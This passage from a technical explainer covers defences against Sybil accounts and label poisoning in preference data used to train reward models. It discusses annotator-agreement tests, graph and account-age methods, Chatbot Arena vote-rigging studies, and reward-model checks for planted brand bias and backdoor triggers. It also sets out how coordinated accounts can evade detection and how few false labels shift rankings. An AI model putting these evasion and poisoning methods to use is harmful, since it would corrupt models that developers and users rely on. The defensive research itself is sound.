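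Like any comparison between accounts, the model also needs shared items or several labels per comparison. Not every account has to label every comparison, and the documentation for the statistics program Stan describes the extension for missing labels as relatively straightforward. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) points out that the original model ignores difficulty, and adds terms for it. Without those terms, an account that happens to receive many near-ties will look less reliable than it is, though random assignment evens this out over many comparisons.

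### When there is no right answer

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each comparison has one right answer. In the running example, it would treat the 30% of honest labels for B on the target comparisons as mistakes. For preferences, the developer can replace the right answer with p, the share of honest annotators who choose A. An account with attention η then chooses A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). A fully attentive account should choose A 70% of the time when 70% of honest annotators do, and it gets no credit for choosing A every time.

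The developer can estimate p from shared items and compare each account's answers with those expected from an attentive annotator. On 20 items that split 70 to 30, an attentive annotator chooses the majority answer about 14 times, give or take two. An account that answers at random chooses it about 10 times, which is low but not remarkable. On 20 items that split 95 to 5, an attentive annotator chooses the majority answer about 19 times, give or take one, so a score of 10 is far outside the normal range. Easy items are therefore better for measuring attention, while contested items show which way an account leans.

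*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) applies this idea to people who vote on answers in a chat service, where the company can't use gold items or repeats because users write their own prompts. The paper proposes drawing the two answers from models of different strength and counting how often each user prefers the stronger one. An EM algorithm then estimates each user's attention. A 60% preference for the stronger model could come from an attentive user when the models are close in strength or from a careless user when they are far apart, so the company also needs a few dozen expert labels to measure the gap.

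The test of the method used 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. The table gives the share of prompts on which a model trained on the labels beat its starting version.

| Chance that an attentive user prefers the stronger model | All users | Filtered by estimated attention | Filtered by true attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

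Filtering helped when the models differed in quality but had no effect when they were equally good. However, the simulated careless users chose at random, and every attentive user's preferences matched those of a single reward model. No user held an honest minority view, so the gain is an optimistic estimate for real people. Stiennon and colleagues found no gain from filtering real workers.

### What a filter removes

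Filtering out inconsistent annotators can shift the ratings if those annotators hold different opinions from the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues measured this effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half rated the prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore made the ratings stricter, and it flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts.

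The researchers also simulated panels of five raters per prompt. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. There was no separate cluster of bad annotators, so any cutoff falls along a continuous range.

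It isn't clear that the stricter verdicts are better. The researchers based this score on how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, compared with how much they varied in general. They did not base it on showing the same prompt twice. Someone who thinks some privacy violations are trivial and others are grave could therefore score as inconsistent for making a sensible distinction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

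A filter based on majority agreement can do more damage to a minority view than an attack would. In the running example, honest annotators choose B on 30% of the target comparisons. This could mean that each annotator sometimes chooses B, or that 30 annotators in 100 reliably prefer it. In the second case, a filter that removes half of those 30 raises the share of labels for A from 70% to 82%, and the reward margin from 0.85 to 1.54. An attacker pushing for A would need a Sybil share of 41% on those comparisons to have the same effect. If the filter removes all 30, no labels for B remain on those comparisons to train the reward model.

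Developers who filter labels should compare the remaining labels with the full original set, topic by topic. If a filter meant to remove careless work mostly removes one side of a disagreement, they need other evidence that those accounts were careless. Down-weighting doubtful labels does less harm than deleting them, but it shifts the result in the same direction.

### Why a Sybil account scores well

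Accounts that label like careful people score well on all these measures, and a Sybil account can do that on everything except its target. Suppose honest annotators choose the majority answer on 84% of ordinary comparisons and 70% of target comparisons. Under random assignment, about four of each Sybil account's 200 comparisons are targets, and it answers the rest honestly.

| Account | Gold items right | Repeats that match | Labels that match the honest majority |
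|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 95% | 95% | 83.7% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sybil | 95% | 95% | 82.3% |

The Sybil account scores 1.4 percentage points lower, but chance alone moves an honest account's score by about 2.6 points. If its operator takes extra care and matches the majority on 90% of the ordinary comparisons, the account scores 88.2% and outranks most honest annotators. A platform that gives more work to its best-scoring accounts would send it more target comparisons.

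Scoring each topic separately helps if the developer has guessed the target. If every honest annotator chooses B 30% of the time, an account that chooses B on all ten shared items about the product stands out, because an honest annotator would do so with a probability of about six in a million. But if 30% of honest annotators reliably prefer B, their records look the same as those of the five Sybil accounts, and the score can't distinguish them.

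A Sybil group that flips the majority label can make honest annotators score lower than its own accounts. With a Sybil share of 40% on the target comparisons, B wins 58% of the labels. The Sybil accounts then match the majority every time, while honest annotators match it 30% of the time. A topic-level cutoff of 0.5 would remove many honest annotators and no Sybil accounts.

An attacker can win individual votes with a share below 40%. If five of the 20 accounts in a specialist pool are Sybils and each comparison gets three labels, 14% of comparisons will have labels from two or more Sybils. On a target comparison, those Sybils outvote the honest account, whose agreement score falls if it chose A.

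The Dawid-Skene model can make this worse, because it gives more weight to accounts that agree with one another. P and Q got their near-perfect records by agreeing with each other. To find out whether two such accounts are independent, a developer has to drop the assumption that they are and test whether they agree more often than their separate habits would explain.

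## Finding groups of accounts that act together

Two honest annotators who see the same comparison often agree because most people prefer the same answer. Beyond that, their choices are roughly independent, so if one picks the unpopular answer, the other is hardly more likely to pick it too. Accounts under one person's or group's control agree more often than this because they follow the same plan or script. A defender can look for this excess agreement between two accounts, across the whole pool, or among the accounts behind one suspicious result.

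### Comparing accounts in pairs

The simplest test counts how often two accounts agree on shared items. A pool of 100 accounts contains 4,950 pairs, so some honest pairs will agree on everything by luck.

| Shared items | Chance that an honest annotator chooses A | Chance that two agree on one item | Honest pairs expected to agree on every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 58% | 21 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 58% | 0.09 |
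| 20 | 0.95 | 90.5% | 672 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 90.5% | 91 |

Perfect agreement between two accounts on 20 items is strong evidence that they are connected if the items are contested, but almost no evidence if they are easy. A fixed rule such as "investigate any pair that agrees 95% of the time" would therefore mostly flag careful people who received easy items. The defender has to weigh each match by how annotators split on that item.

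Agreement on an unpopular answer is much stronger evidence that two accounts are under common control than agreement on a popular one. Suppose honest annotators choose A, the popular answer, with probability p. Two independent accounts both choose B with probability (1 − p)², but two accounts that follow one answer sheet do so with probability 1 − p. A shared B therefore multiplies the odds of common control by 1/(1 − p), and a shared A multiplies them by only 1/p. On an easy item with p = 0.95, these factors are 20 and 1.05. If two accounts agree on 20 such items, always on the popular answer, the odds rise by a factor of less than 3. If three of the 20 matches are on the unpopular answer, the factor is about 19,000. In practice, the calculation must also allow for occasional mistakes in following the answer sheet, because otherwise a single disagreement would rule out common control.

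### Searching for larger groups

When accounts share no items, a defender can still pool them by topic. In the running example, the probability that five honest accounts would choose B on all 20 of their target comparisons is about 3.5 in 100 billion, but the defender doesn't know which five accounts to pool. There are about 75 million ways to choose five accounts from 100. If each account has labelled four target comparisons, the expected number of honest groups with a perfect record for B is 75 million times 3.5 in 100 billion, or about 0.003. A perfect record is therefore still evidence of coordination, even after the defender has checked every possible group of five.

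The result holds only if the defender picked the topic beforehand. Someone who searches 50 topics of this kind should expect 0.13 such groups by chance, so finding one would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

The calculation also assumes that every honest annotator has the same 30% chance of choosing B. If 30 honest accounts reliably prefer B instead, they alone form 142,506 groups of five with perfect records. Annotators' mistakes are roughly independent given the item, but their tastes are not, and this is the main weakness of every agreement test on preference data. People who share a taste agree repeatedly even if they have never met.

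### What it costs a group to hide

A party that expects such tests can have its accounts choose A on some target comparisons so that they disagree with one another. This weakens its influence on the labels.

| Chance that a Sybil account chooses B on a target comparison | Chance that two Sybil accounts agree | Sybil share on the target that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 82% | 33.3% |
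| 80% | 68% | 40% |
| 70% | 58% | 50% |

If Sybil accounts choose B 70% of the time, two of them agree exactly as often as two honest accounts, so counting matches can't distinguish them. Under random assignment, the party then needs half of the accounts, instead of 29%, to produce a tie. Its accounts would also still choose B too often, about 14 times over 20 shared items about the product, compared with 6 for an honest annotator. To remove that difference, the party would have to choose B only 30% of the time, which amounts to labelling honestly.

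Shared items are easy to spot if ordinary comparisons get one label each, because a party with several accounts will notice when the same comparison reaches two of them. It can then answer honestly on every repeat and keep voting for B elsewhere. Larger pools of shared items don't solve this, because two accounts can be compared only on items that both have seen. Matches on identical items are therefore best at catching scripts and inattentive operators. Against a careful party, the defender should also check how accounts label different comparisons about the same topic, which the party can't recognize as a test.

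### Checking the whole table of agreement rates

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) tests all pairs of annotators at once. It uses the Dawid-Skene model, in which each annotator has a table of error rates, and these tables determine how often any two honest annotators agree. If responses A and B are each the correct choice equally often, two annotators who are right 90% and 80% of the time should agree on 74% of items (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and two who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68%. If the second pair agrees on 95%, their error rates can't explain it.

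With K possible answers, each table has K² entries, so each annotator's part in the agreement rates reduces to a list of K² numbers:

agreement rate of annotators m and m′ = v(m) · v(m′)

Here v(m) is the list for annotator m, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For two-way choices, each list has four numbers, so the 4,950 agreement rates among 100 honest accounts must all follow from 400 numbers. Adversaries' agreement rates with honest annotators also fit this pattern, provided the adversaries haven't seen the honest answers, but their agreement rates with one another don't.

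The method uses that break as follows.

1. It computes the agreement rate for every pair that has items in common and leaves the other pairs blank.
2. It splits this matrix of rates into a part that a few numbers per annotator can explain and a remainder with few large entries.
3. It tries to write each annotator's column in the explained part as a combination of other annotators' columns, and sorts annotators into two groups according to who helps to reconstruct whom.
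4. It decides which group is honest. The defender can assume that honest annotators form the majority, or name one annotator who is certainly honest.
5. It merges the labels of the suspected group into a single vote per item and combines that vote with the labels of the honest group.

The last step limits the damage even if the party has many accounts, because a suspected group of 40 accounts counts as one annotator.

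Traganitis and Giannakis assume that there are more than K² honest annotators who differ from one another, which means at least five for two-way choices. The method could then in principle handle 95 adversaries among 100 accounts, but the actual limit depends on step 4. A defender who relies on an honest majority can't handle more than 50% adversaries. With one trusted annotator, the defender could handle a larger share if the sorting in step 3 is correct.

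The main simulation had 60 annotators, three possible answers and 5,000 items, and each annotator labelled about a fifth of the items. The adversaries gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the right answer on the rest. The method identified them almost perfectly and kept its accuracy, while the accuracy of the ordinary Dawid-Skene algorithm soon fell to about 50% as the number of adversaries grew. In a harder version, the adversaries made independent, honest-looking mistakes on the items they weren't attacking. The method still found them when they were numerous or attacked many items, but when they attacked few items, it put all the annotators into one group and reported no adversaries.

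The researchers also turned some of the annotators in six real datasets into simulated adversaries. The method usually outperformed competing methods, although its accuracy dipped on some datasets when 10% of annotators were adversaries. The simulated adversaries attacked 50% or 90% of the items, whereas an account in the running example attacks about 2%.

That difference defeats the method. If honest annotators choose the popular answer 84% of the time on ordinary comparisons, two of them agree on about 72.8% of all comparisons. Two Sybil accounts that label everything except the target honestly agree on about 73.7%. A developer would need about 11,000 shared items to tell these rates apart for one pair with reasonable confidence, more than 50 times what an account labels in total. Running the method on one sensitive topic at a time would make the difference between the rates far larger,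 but the developer would need enough shared items on that topic. A group of honest people with a common taste would also break the pattern, and the method could not distinguish them from adversaries.

### Comparing the accounts behind a result

A defender can also examine the annotators' accounts rather than their choices. *Strength in Numbers* (Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues, 2015) describes Stamper, a system for ratings on sites such as Yelp. Stamper compares the accounts behind one set of ratings, such as all the reviews of a restaurant, with the accounts behind sets known to be clean. Many honest people have few friends on a site and a recent sign-up date, so these traits don't prove that an account is fake. But if nearly all of a restaurant's reviewers have them, the reviews are suspicious as a group, even if nobody can say which reviewers are fake.

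Stamper first averages the clean results into a reference distribution for some measure of standing, such as the number of friends. It then computes how far each result's distribution P departs from the reference Q:

divergence = Σ (P(i) − Q(i)) × log(P(i)/Q(i))

The sum covers the ranges into which the measure is divided, and is zero when the distributions are identical. To set the threshold, Stamper finds the first and third quartiles of the divergences of all results. It flags any result whose divergence exceeds the third quartile by more than three times the gap between the quartiles.

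The test covered 3,579 San Francisco businesses with more than 100 Yelp reviews each and used eight measures of standing. Yelp's own filter for suspicious reviews served as the ground truth.

| Share of reviews that Yelp had filtered | Businesses | Flagged by Stamper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3 (6%) |
| Up to 10% | 2,280 | 68 (3%) |
| 10–30% | 1,089 | 161 (15%) |
| 30–50% | 82 | 58 (71%) |
| More than 50% | 74 | 72 (97%) |

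Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with Yelp as much as accuracy. They still fall steeply when fakes are a minority. Viswanath and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy suffers when fewer than 10% of accounts are Sybils, and they apply the method only to results with at least about 100 participants.

An attacker can make new accounts look active but can't change when they joined. Researchers examined the followers of 69,409 popular Twitter users. Checking the followers' own follower counts flagged 620 of these users, and checking their join dates flagged 1,129. Both checks flagged only 49. The researchers also bought followers for ten test accounts, and for nine of them, most of the purchased followers had joined on one day or within a few days. Older accounts cost more. A new Facebook account sold for $0.51 and a four-year-old one for $15.

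For preference labels, one could examine all the votes for B on one product. In the running example, about 72 honest accounts choose B on the product at least once, so the five Sybil accounts are only 6.5% of the accounts behind B, which is below the range in which Stamper works well. Counting labels instead of accounts helps, because the Sybil accounts supply 15% of the labels for B. Suppose all five joined in the same week, along with 2% of the honest accounts. Accounts from that week would then supply about 17% of the labels for B on the product but only 2% of those for A. This comparison works even if the accounts have labeled no items in common, and a party can avoid it only by opening accounts gradually or buying old ones.

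A developer should compare annotators who chose answer B with those who chose answer A on the same topic, not with the whole pool. Medical questions, for example, may go to a specialist team hired in one month, and the team's sign-up dates would look odd next to everyone else's whichever answers its members chose.

### Following links between accounts

Graph methods spread suspicion or trust from known accounts to unknown ones through the connections between them. *SybilBelief* (Gong, Frank and Mittal, 2013) represents a social network as a graph of linked accounts. An attacker can create any number of links among its own accounts, but it is harder to get honest users to link to them, so linked accounts tend to be either both fake or both honest.

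If an account's neighbours are already known, SybilBelief computes the probability that the account is honest as:

P(honest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ J × x + h)))

For each neighbour, x is 1 if it is honest and −1 if it is a Sybil account. J is the strength of the link, and h is any other evidence about the account. With no other evidence and the researchers' usual link strength of about 2.2, an account with one honest neighbour has a 90% chance of being honest. With one Sybil neighbour the chance is 10%, and with two it is about 1%. The status of most neighbours is unknown at first, so the algorithm passes estimates back and forth along the links until the estimates stop changing.

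In simulations with 1,000 honest accounts and 500 links between honest and Sybil accounts, SybilBelief wrongly rejected fewer than five honest accounts, starting from only one labeled account of each type. With 100 labeled accounts of each type, it still worked fairly well when 49% of the labels were wrong. But Gong and colleagues never tested it on real Sybil accounts. They combined real social networks with artificial Sybil regions, because they couldn't find a network with reliable information about both.

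The method depends on links that reflect trust. Gong and colleagues cite earlier findings that friendships on the Chinese network RenRen did not separate honest from Sybil accounts, while invitations on the Spanish network Tuenti did. Annotation platforms usually have no friendship links, and Viswanath and colleagues note that many other crowdsourcing systems also lack them. Most annotators work alone, and an account without links stays at a 50% probability of being fake.

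The closest substitutes are referrals, shared payees, shared devices and shared network addresses. Referrals resemble Tuenti's invitations, although an account can be sold after an honest person has referred it. The other links need different strengths. If the developer sets the strength for a shared payee at 2.2, one known Sybil neighbour lowers an account's chance of being honest to 10%. A shared network address might belong to a university or an internet café, so the developer could set its strength at 0.4, which would lower the chance only to 40%. With so few links, a simple list of accounts that share a payee or device will often be as useful as the full algorithm. A graph becomes worthwhile when accounts are linked through several steps, for instance from one payee to a device and then to a second payee.

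### Comparing what each account teaches the model

FoolsGold, which Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh published in 2018, comes from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send a server only updates, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters. FoolsGold adds up each participant's updates over time and compares their directions. Sybil accounts with a common goal push the model in the same direction, so the server gives less weight to participants whose updates are unusually similar. The method assumes that honest participants hold different data and therefore push in different directions. It can't detect an attacker with only one account.

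A developer could treat each account's labels as one participant's update. Each label shifts the reward model's scores, and a label that contradicts those scores shifts them more. Adding up the shifts from an account's 200 labels gives the direction in which that account would move the model. The developer can then compare accounts even if they have never labelled the same pair of responses.

Preference data reverses FoolsGold's main assumption. Under random assignment, honest accounts receive a similar mix of work and push an untrained model in much the same direction, so the most typical annotators would look the most alike. The developer therefore has to measure the pushes against a model that has already learned the common preferences, so that only each account's departures from them remain. That model must not have been trained on the suspect labels, because it might then already predict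 B on the target, and the Sybil labels would barely push it. The developer can avoid this problem by training the model on a trusted set of comparisons, labelled by vetted people and kept apart from the general pool.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the dataset has 50 equally common topics, that comparisons on the same topic push the model in the same direction, and that different topics push it in unrelated directions. Similarity runs from −1 for opposite pushes to 1 for identical ones. Under random assignment, two Sybil accounts in the running example would have a similarity of about 0.23, since only four of each account's 200 labels concern the product. About 240 of the 4,465 honest pairs would be at least that similar by chance. If annotators choose their own tasks and the five accounts take all 400 target comparisons, the similarity rises above 0.99. The method would therefore work well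 against a concentrated attack but would struggle when random assignment gives each Sybil account only a few target comparisons. Computing the similarity separately for each topic would help in that case, but with about four product labels per account, it would mostly repeat the count of votes for B.

### Vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena

The closest experiments on comparisons of language-model answers concern Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks the models by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. A manipulator there wants to raise one model's rank, so they must recognize its answers before voting for them. The voters are unpaid members of the public who write their own prompts, so the site has less control than an annotation platform.

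Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, recognized which model had written an answer with more than 95% accuracy by comparing the words in the answers. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, fewer than 1,000 false votes usually moved a model by one place. Raising one model from fifth to first took 3,127 votes. To cast them, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts, or about 66 per vote, because the site picks models at random and the target seldom appeared.

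Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that a vote between two other models also shifts the target model's rank, because all the models' scores depend on one another. By rigging these votes too, they could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. Labels for a reward model might have similar side effects, since all comparisons train the same parameters. A defender who suspects an attempt to promote one product should therefore also look at comparisons about its rivals.

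In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used a dataset of 55,000 votes. When 10% of the votes were adversarial, all three models they tested rose by at least four places. They also gave four motivated computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions. The students' agreement scored between −0.12 and 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A filter that removes people for disagreeing would have little evidence to use on such questions, and an adversary can choose them to hide its votes.

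The most recent of these experiments, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used about 100,000 votes. False votes equal to about 10% of the dataset raised some models by up to 20 places, and false votes equal to less than 2% of it were often enough to raise a model two or three places. The number of votes an attack needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

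These four teams tried or proposed several defences.

| Defence | How the researchers assessed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bot detection | Zhao and colleagues ran 100 prompts through the live site by script, voting only for ties | The script got past both detection services |
| A new prompt for every vote | Huang and colleagues estimated the attacker's costs | About $2.20 per prompt, compared with $440 in total for an attack on an undefended site |
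| Testing each user's votes against normal voting | Huang and colleagues simulated attackers | Caught those who voted at random when the target was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking |
| Publishing a slightly wrong ranking | Huang and colleagues simulated attackers who copied it | More noise caught more attackers but made the ranking less useful |
| Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models | Fleisig and colleagues added copies of existing models to help a target | The largest gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81 |
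| Looking for voters who always help one model | Fleisig and colleagues proposed it | No test |

At $2.20 per prompt, the 206,000 prompts in the example above would cost about $450,000. This estimate assumes that the attacker must train a new detector for every prompt. The attacker could avoid this if the target model's answers carried a hidden mark.

The test of each user's votes is the most relevant to annotation. Huang and colleagues calculate how likely an ordinary voter would be to cast a user's votes, then simulate many ordinary voters for comparison. They flag the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated records look as unusual. By chance, this would flag about one of 95 honest accounts, or about 10,000 of a million. The attackers who escaped detection behaved like ordinary voters whenever the target was absent, which is also how a Sybil annotator keeps a good record. A platform that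 shows annotators how others labelled the same comparisons would help Sybil annotators do this, just as the public ranking helped the simulated voters.

None of these tests looked for several accounts acting together. Huang and colleagues judged each user separately, and Fleisig and colleagues say that false votes remain hard to detect if a group splits them among its members or a user mixes them with honest ones. There is therefore still no published test of group detection in preference data against a realistic attacker. Every attack in these experiments was simulated, and Huang and colleagues report that the site's developers knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

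Fleisig and colleagues also simulated manipulators who vote honestly but write prompts in a language the target model handles well. Extra prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd to 18th place. Where annotators write their own prompts, a group could flood a reward model's training data with ones that favour the group's product. No agreement test would detect this, so the defender would have to look for unusual clusters of prompts and check which accounts wrote them.

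### Innocent causes of the same signals

Annotators can agree, share equipment and work the same hours without any plan to manipulate the data. Investigators can often use the platform's records to distinguish these annotators' accounts from Sybil accounts.

| Innocent cause | Signals it shares with Sybil accounts | Evidence for the innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared office | Same network address and working hours, and answers that colleagues have discussed | Separate payees, and similar agreement among everyone at the site on all topics |
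| Household | Shared payee, device or taste | Identity checks that find different people, and sessions that overlap in time |
| Training | Sign-up dates close together, and the same unusual rule for choosing answers | Other people with the same trainer follow the rule, and their choices changed after the training |
| Instructions | A sudden rise in agreement | The rise coincides with a new version of the instructions and affects unconnected accounts too |
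| Use of the same chatbot | Matching mistakes on all kinds of comparison | The choices match that chatbot's own, including on subjects nobody has a reason to slant |

Discussion alone can have a large effect, as it did among the researchers in the summarization project. Using a chatbot may break the platform's rules and spoil the labels, but it doesn't show that one party runs the accounts.

Two signals are weaker evidence of coordination when they can have the same innocent cause. In the running example, the five Sybil accounts form ten pairs, and the pool contains 4,940 others. A test for similar labeling that catches all ten but also flags 1% of the rest would flag about 59 pairs, of which only 17% are Sybil pairs. Suppose five of the other pairs are couples who share a bank account. If sharing an account had nothing to do with how people label, we would expect only 0.05 innocent pairs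 to show both signals. But couples talk to each other, and if half of them agree closely enough to be flagged, 2.5 innocent pairs will show both signals alongside the ten Sybil pairs, so one in five of the pairs flagged twice will be innocent.

The developer can collect further evidence by sending altered versions of the target comparisons to the suspected accounts and to some other accounts as controls. One version replaces the product's name with a rival's throughout the prompt and both answers. People who like enthusiastic answers will choose the flattering one again, while accounts that promote the product have no reason to. A loyal customer might respond like a promoter, so the developer can also make the flattering answer plainly bad, for example by having it ignore the question. Most loyal customers would then reject it, but a script might still choose it.

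A careful manipulator would reject it too, since they lose very little by giving a few honest labels. The developer then can't tell five fans from one person with five accounts by the labels alone, and needs evidence about who is working. Useful evidence includes a fresh identity check on each account, a payment trail that leads to one person, or sessions that never overlap although each account works many hours a week. Without any of these, the agreement is a reason to quarantine the labels for review but doesn't prove that the accounts are Sybils.

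## Testing the labels and the reward model for damage

A developer who has no account evidence, such as a shared payee or a repeated identity check, can still test the labels and the reward model trained on them. These tests can reveal that the model favours one product and help trace the labels responsible. They can't reveal why an account chose as it did, because a false label and an honest minority label have the same effect on the model.

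### Why overall accuracy is no evidence of safety

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a test set, meaning the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. If an attack in the running example completely reverses the model's ranking on comparisons about the target, accuracy on those comparisons falls from 70% to 30%. But they make up only 2% of the test set, so overall accuracy falls by just 0.8 percentage points. With 2,000 test comparisons, overall accuracy varies by about that much by chance.

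A poisoned model can even outscore a clean one if the test labels come from the same accounts as the training data. At a 40% Sybil share on the target comparisons, 58% of the test labels for those comparisons are for B. A poisoned model that prefers B would score 58% on them, and a clean model that prefers A would score 42%. Test labels should therefore come from the trusted set.

The developer also needs tests that look for narrow damage.

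| Check | What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Trusted labels on each sensitive subject, scored separately | Accuracy falls on one subject while the rest stay level |
| Brand | The same prompt and answers with a rival's name swapped in | The reward margin depends on the name |
| Praise and criticism | Two similar answers, one praising a company and one criticizing it | A much stronger preference for praise than with other companies |
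| Language | The same comparison in translation | The ranking changes in one language |
| Possible trigger | Prompts with and without a suspicious phrase | A harmful answer wins only when the phrase is present |

Most of these checks need no new labels, because the developer can compute a margin for any pair of answers, but they do need a baseline. In the Anthropic data that Baumgärtner and colleagues used, a clean reward model preferred a favourable mention of a name to an unfavourable one 64% of the time, averaged over six names. After an attack promoting a name, the figure was 96%. Because some preference for praise is normal, the developer should look for a company whose result differs from its rivals' or from the same company's result in an earlier model.

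Each language needs its own check because some have so few annotators that a handful of accounts can make up a large share of them. Triggers are the hardest to test because nobody can try every phrase. Searching for them is mainly worthwhile where annotators write prompts, because the developer can then list phrases that a few accounts use repeatedly. A phrase close to the real trigger may be enough, since PoisonBench found that backdoors also respond to similar triggers. A developer who checks many brands or phrases will flag a few by chance, so each flag needs a second test with new comparisons.

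### Filtering out surprising labels

Loss-based filtering looks for individual false labels. The developer trains a reward model on all the labels, then removes or reads those with the highest loss. This works well for careless mistakes on easy comparisons. If the model gives the right answer a 95% chance, a label for the wrong one has a loss of 3.0, compared with 0.05 for a correct label.

Filtering out high-loss labels works badly on the running example. With a 5% Sybil share, the model gives A a 66.5% chance on the target comparisons, so every label for B has a loss of 1.09. If the model gives the majority answer an 84% chance on every ordinary comparison, each minority label there has a loss of 1.83, and honest annotators supply about 3,100 of them. A filter that starts with the highest losses could therefore delete 15% of the dataset without removing any false labels. If it then moved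 on to the target comparisons, it would reach 134 labels for B with identical losses, 114 of them honest. Removing all 134 would eliminate the false labels, but also every honest label for B on those comparisons.

In a larger attack, the filter removes honest labels for A first because they have the higher loss. At a 40% share, the trained model scores B above A, so the loss is 0.87 for a label for A and only 0.54 for a label for B. Deleting 100 of the honest labels for A would move the margin from −0.32 to −1.23.

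Scoring each account's labels with a model trained on everyone else's prevents the model from simply memorizing them, but the training data still includes labels from the other Sybil accounts. A model trained only on the trusted set would avoid their influence, but honest and false labels for B would still have the same loss. High loss is therefore best used to choose which labels reviewers read.

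### Defences borrowed from other kinds of poisoning

Wu and colleagues tested four existing defences against their label-flipping attacks. Other researchers had developed the defences for ordinary classification or regression, where each item usually has a right answer.

| Defence | How it works | Language data, 0.3% of labels flipped | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral outlier removal | Removes comparisons that stand out statistically in the model's representation of the text or other input | No significant effect | Generally ineffective |
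| Meta-Sift | Trains and evaluates models repeatedly to separate clean data from poisoned data | Not tested, because of the cost | No consistent protection |
| Loss outlier removal | Trains a model, removes the labels with the highest loss, and trains again | No significant effect | Usually little effect, but close to ALIBI on Atari games |
| ALIBI | Adds random noise to the labels, then estimates the likely originals | No significant effect | The best of the four overall, but only a partial defence |

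ALIBI did best on the Amazon product reviews. With 10% of labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped considerably with two of the three simulated robots. It did not help on the language data, which most resembles a chatbot's preference data.

The conditions favored the defender. The loss filter removed 1.5 times as many labels as the attacker had flipped, a number that a real developer couldn't calculate without knowing the size of the attack. The researchers also hadn't designed their attacks to be stealthy. The defenses probably failed because flipping a label leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged, so only the preference itself looks odd.

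A defender has slightly more to look for when the attacker adds new answers. In the Anthropic data that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, a single name would appear in more than 4% of the comparisons, which a simple count of company names could reveal. They consider detection ineffective against their attack because the planted answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning, but that resemblance doesn't hide how often a name appears. Counting names would not help in the running example, where the attacker writes no answers.

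The researchers suggest keeping the data for different training stages separate. In their main experiments, the preferred answers from the poisoned dataset were also used to fine-tune the language model. The language model therefore learned to write the planted kind of answer, and the reward model learned to favour it. When the researchers had a clean reward model rank the poisoned language model's answers, it rarely picked ones containing the name chosen for the attack until most of the answers contained it. They only simulated this ranking step and didn't continue training on the clean model's choices.

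The experiments also give a rough idea of when poisoning one stage would be enough. An attacker who can reach only the reward model would probably need the clean language model to already mention the name in the desired way in more than 5.3% of its answers. An attacker who can reach only the fine-tuning data would probably need a reward model that prefers the planted answers more than 82.8% of the time, though one attack produced some of the desired mentions with a reward model that preferred them only 71.4% of the time. Separation therefore protects best against a name that would otherwise rarely come up. The developer in the running example would gain less from it, because a model asked about a particular product will mention it anyway and may well flatter it in more than one answer in 20.

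### Filtering by features or by consensus

A filter can also use what the reward model has learned about the content of answers. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature matches a recognizable theme, such as insulting language or a refusal to help with a crime.

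From 16,384 features, the researchers kept 32 that differed strongly between chosen and rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated as clearly related to safety. They then scored each comparison by how much safer the chosen answer looked than the rejected one on these features. They flipped the labels with the highest scores to attack the reward model, and removed the comparisons with the lowest scores to clean the data. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

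| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 0.5% flipped by feature score | 83.1% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
| 5% flipped by feature score | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |
| 5% flipped at random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 4% removed by feature score | 94.2% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
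| 4% removed by reward margin | 92.8% | 88.8% | 94.5% | 91.9% |
| 4% removed at random | 93.0% | 91.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |

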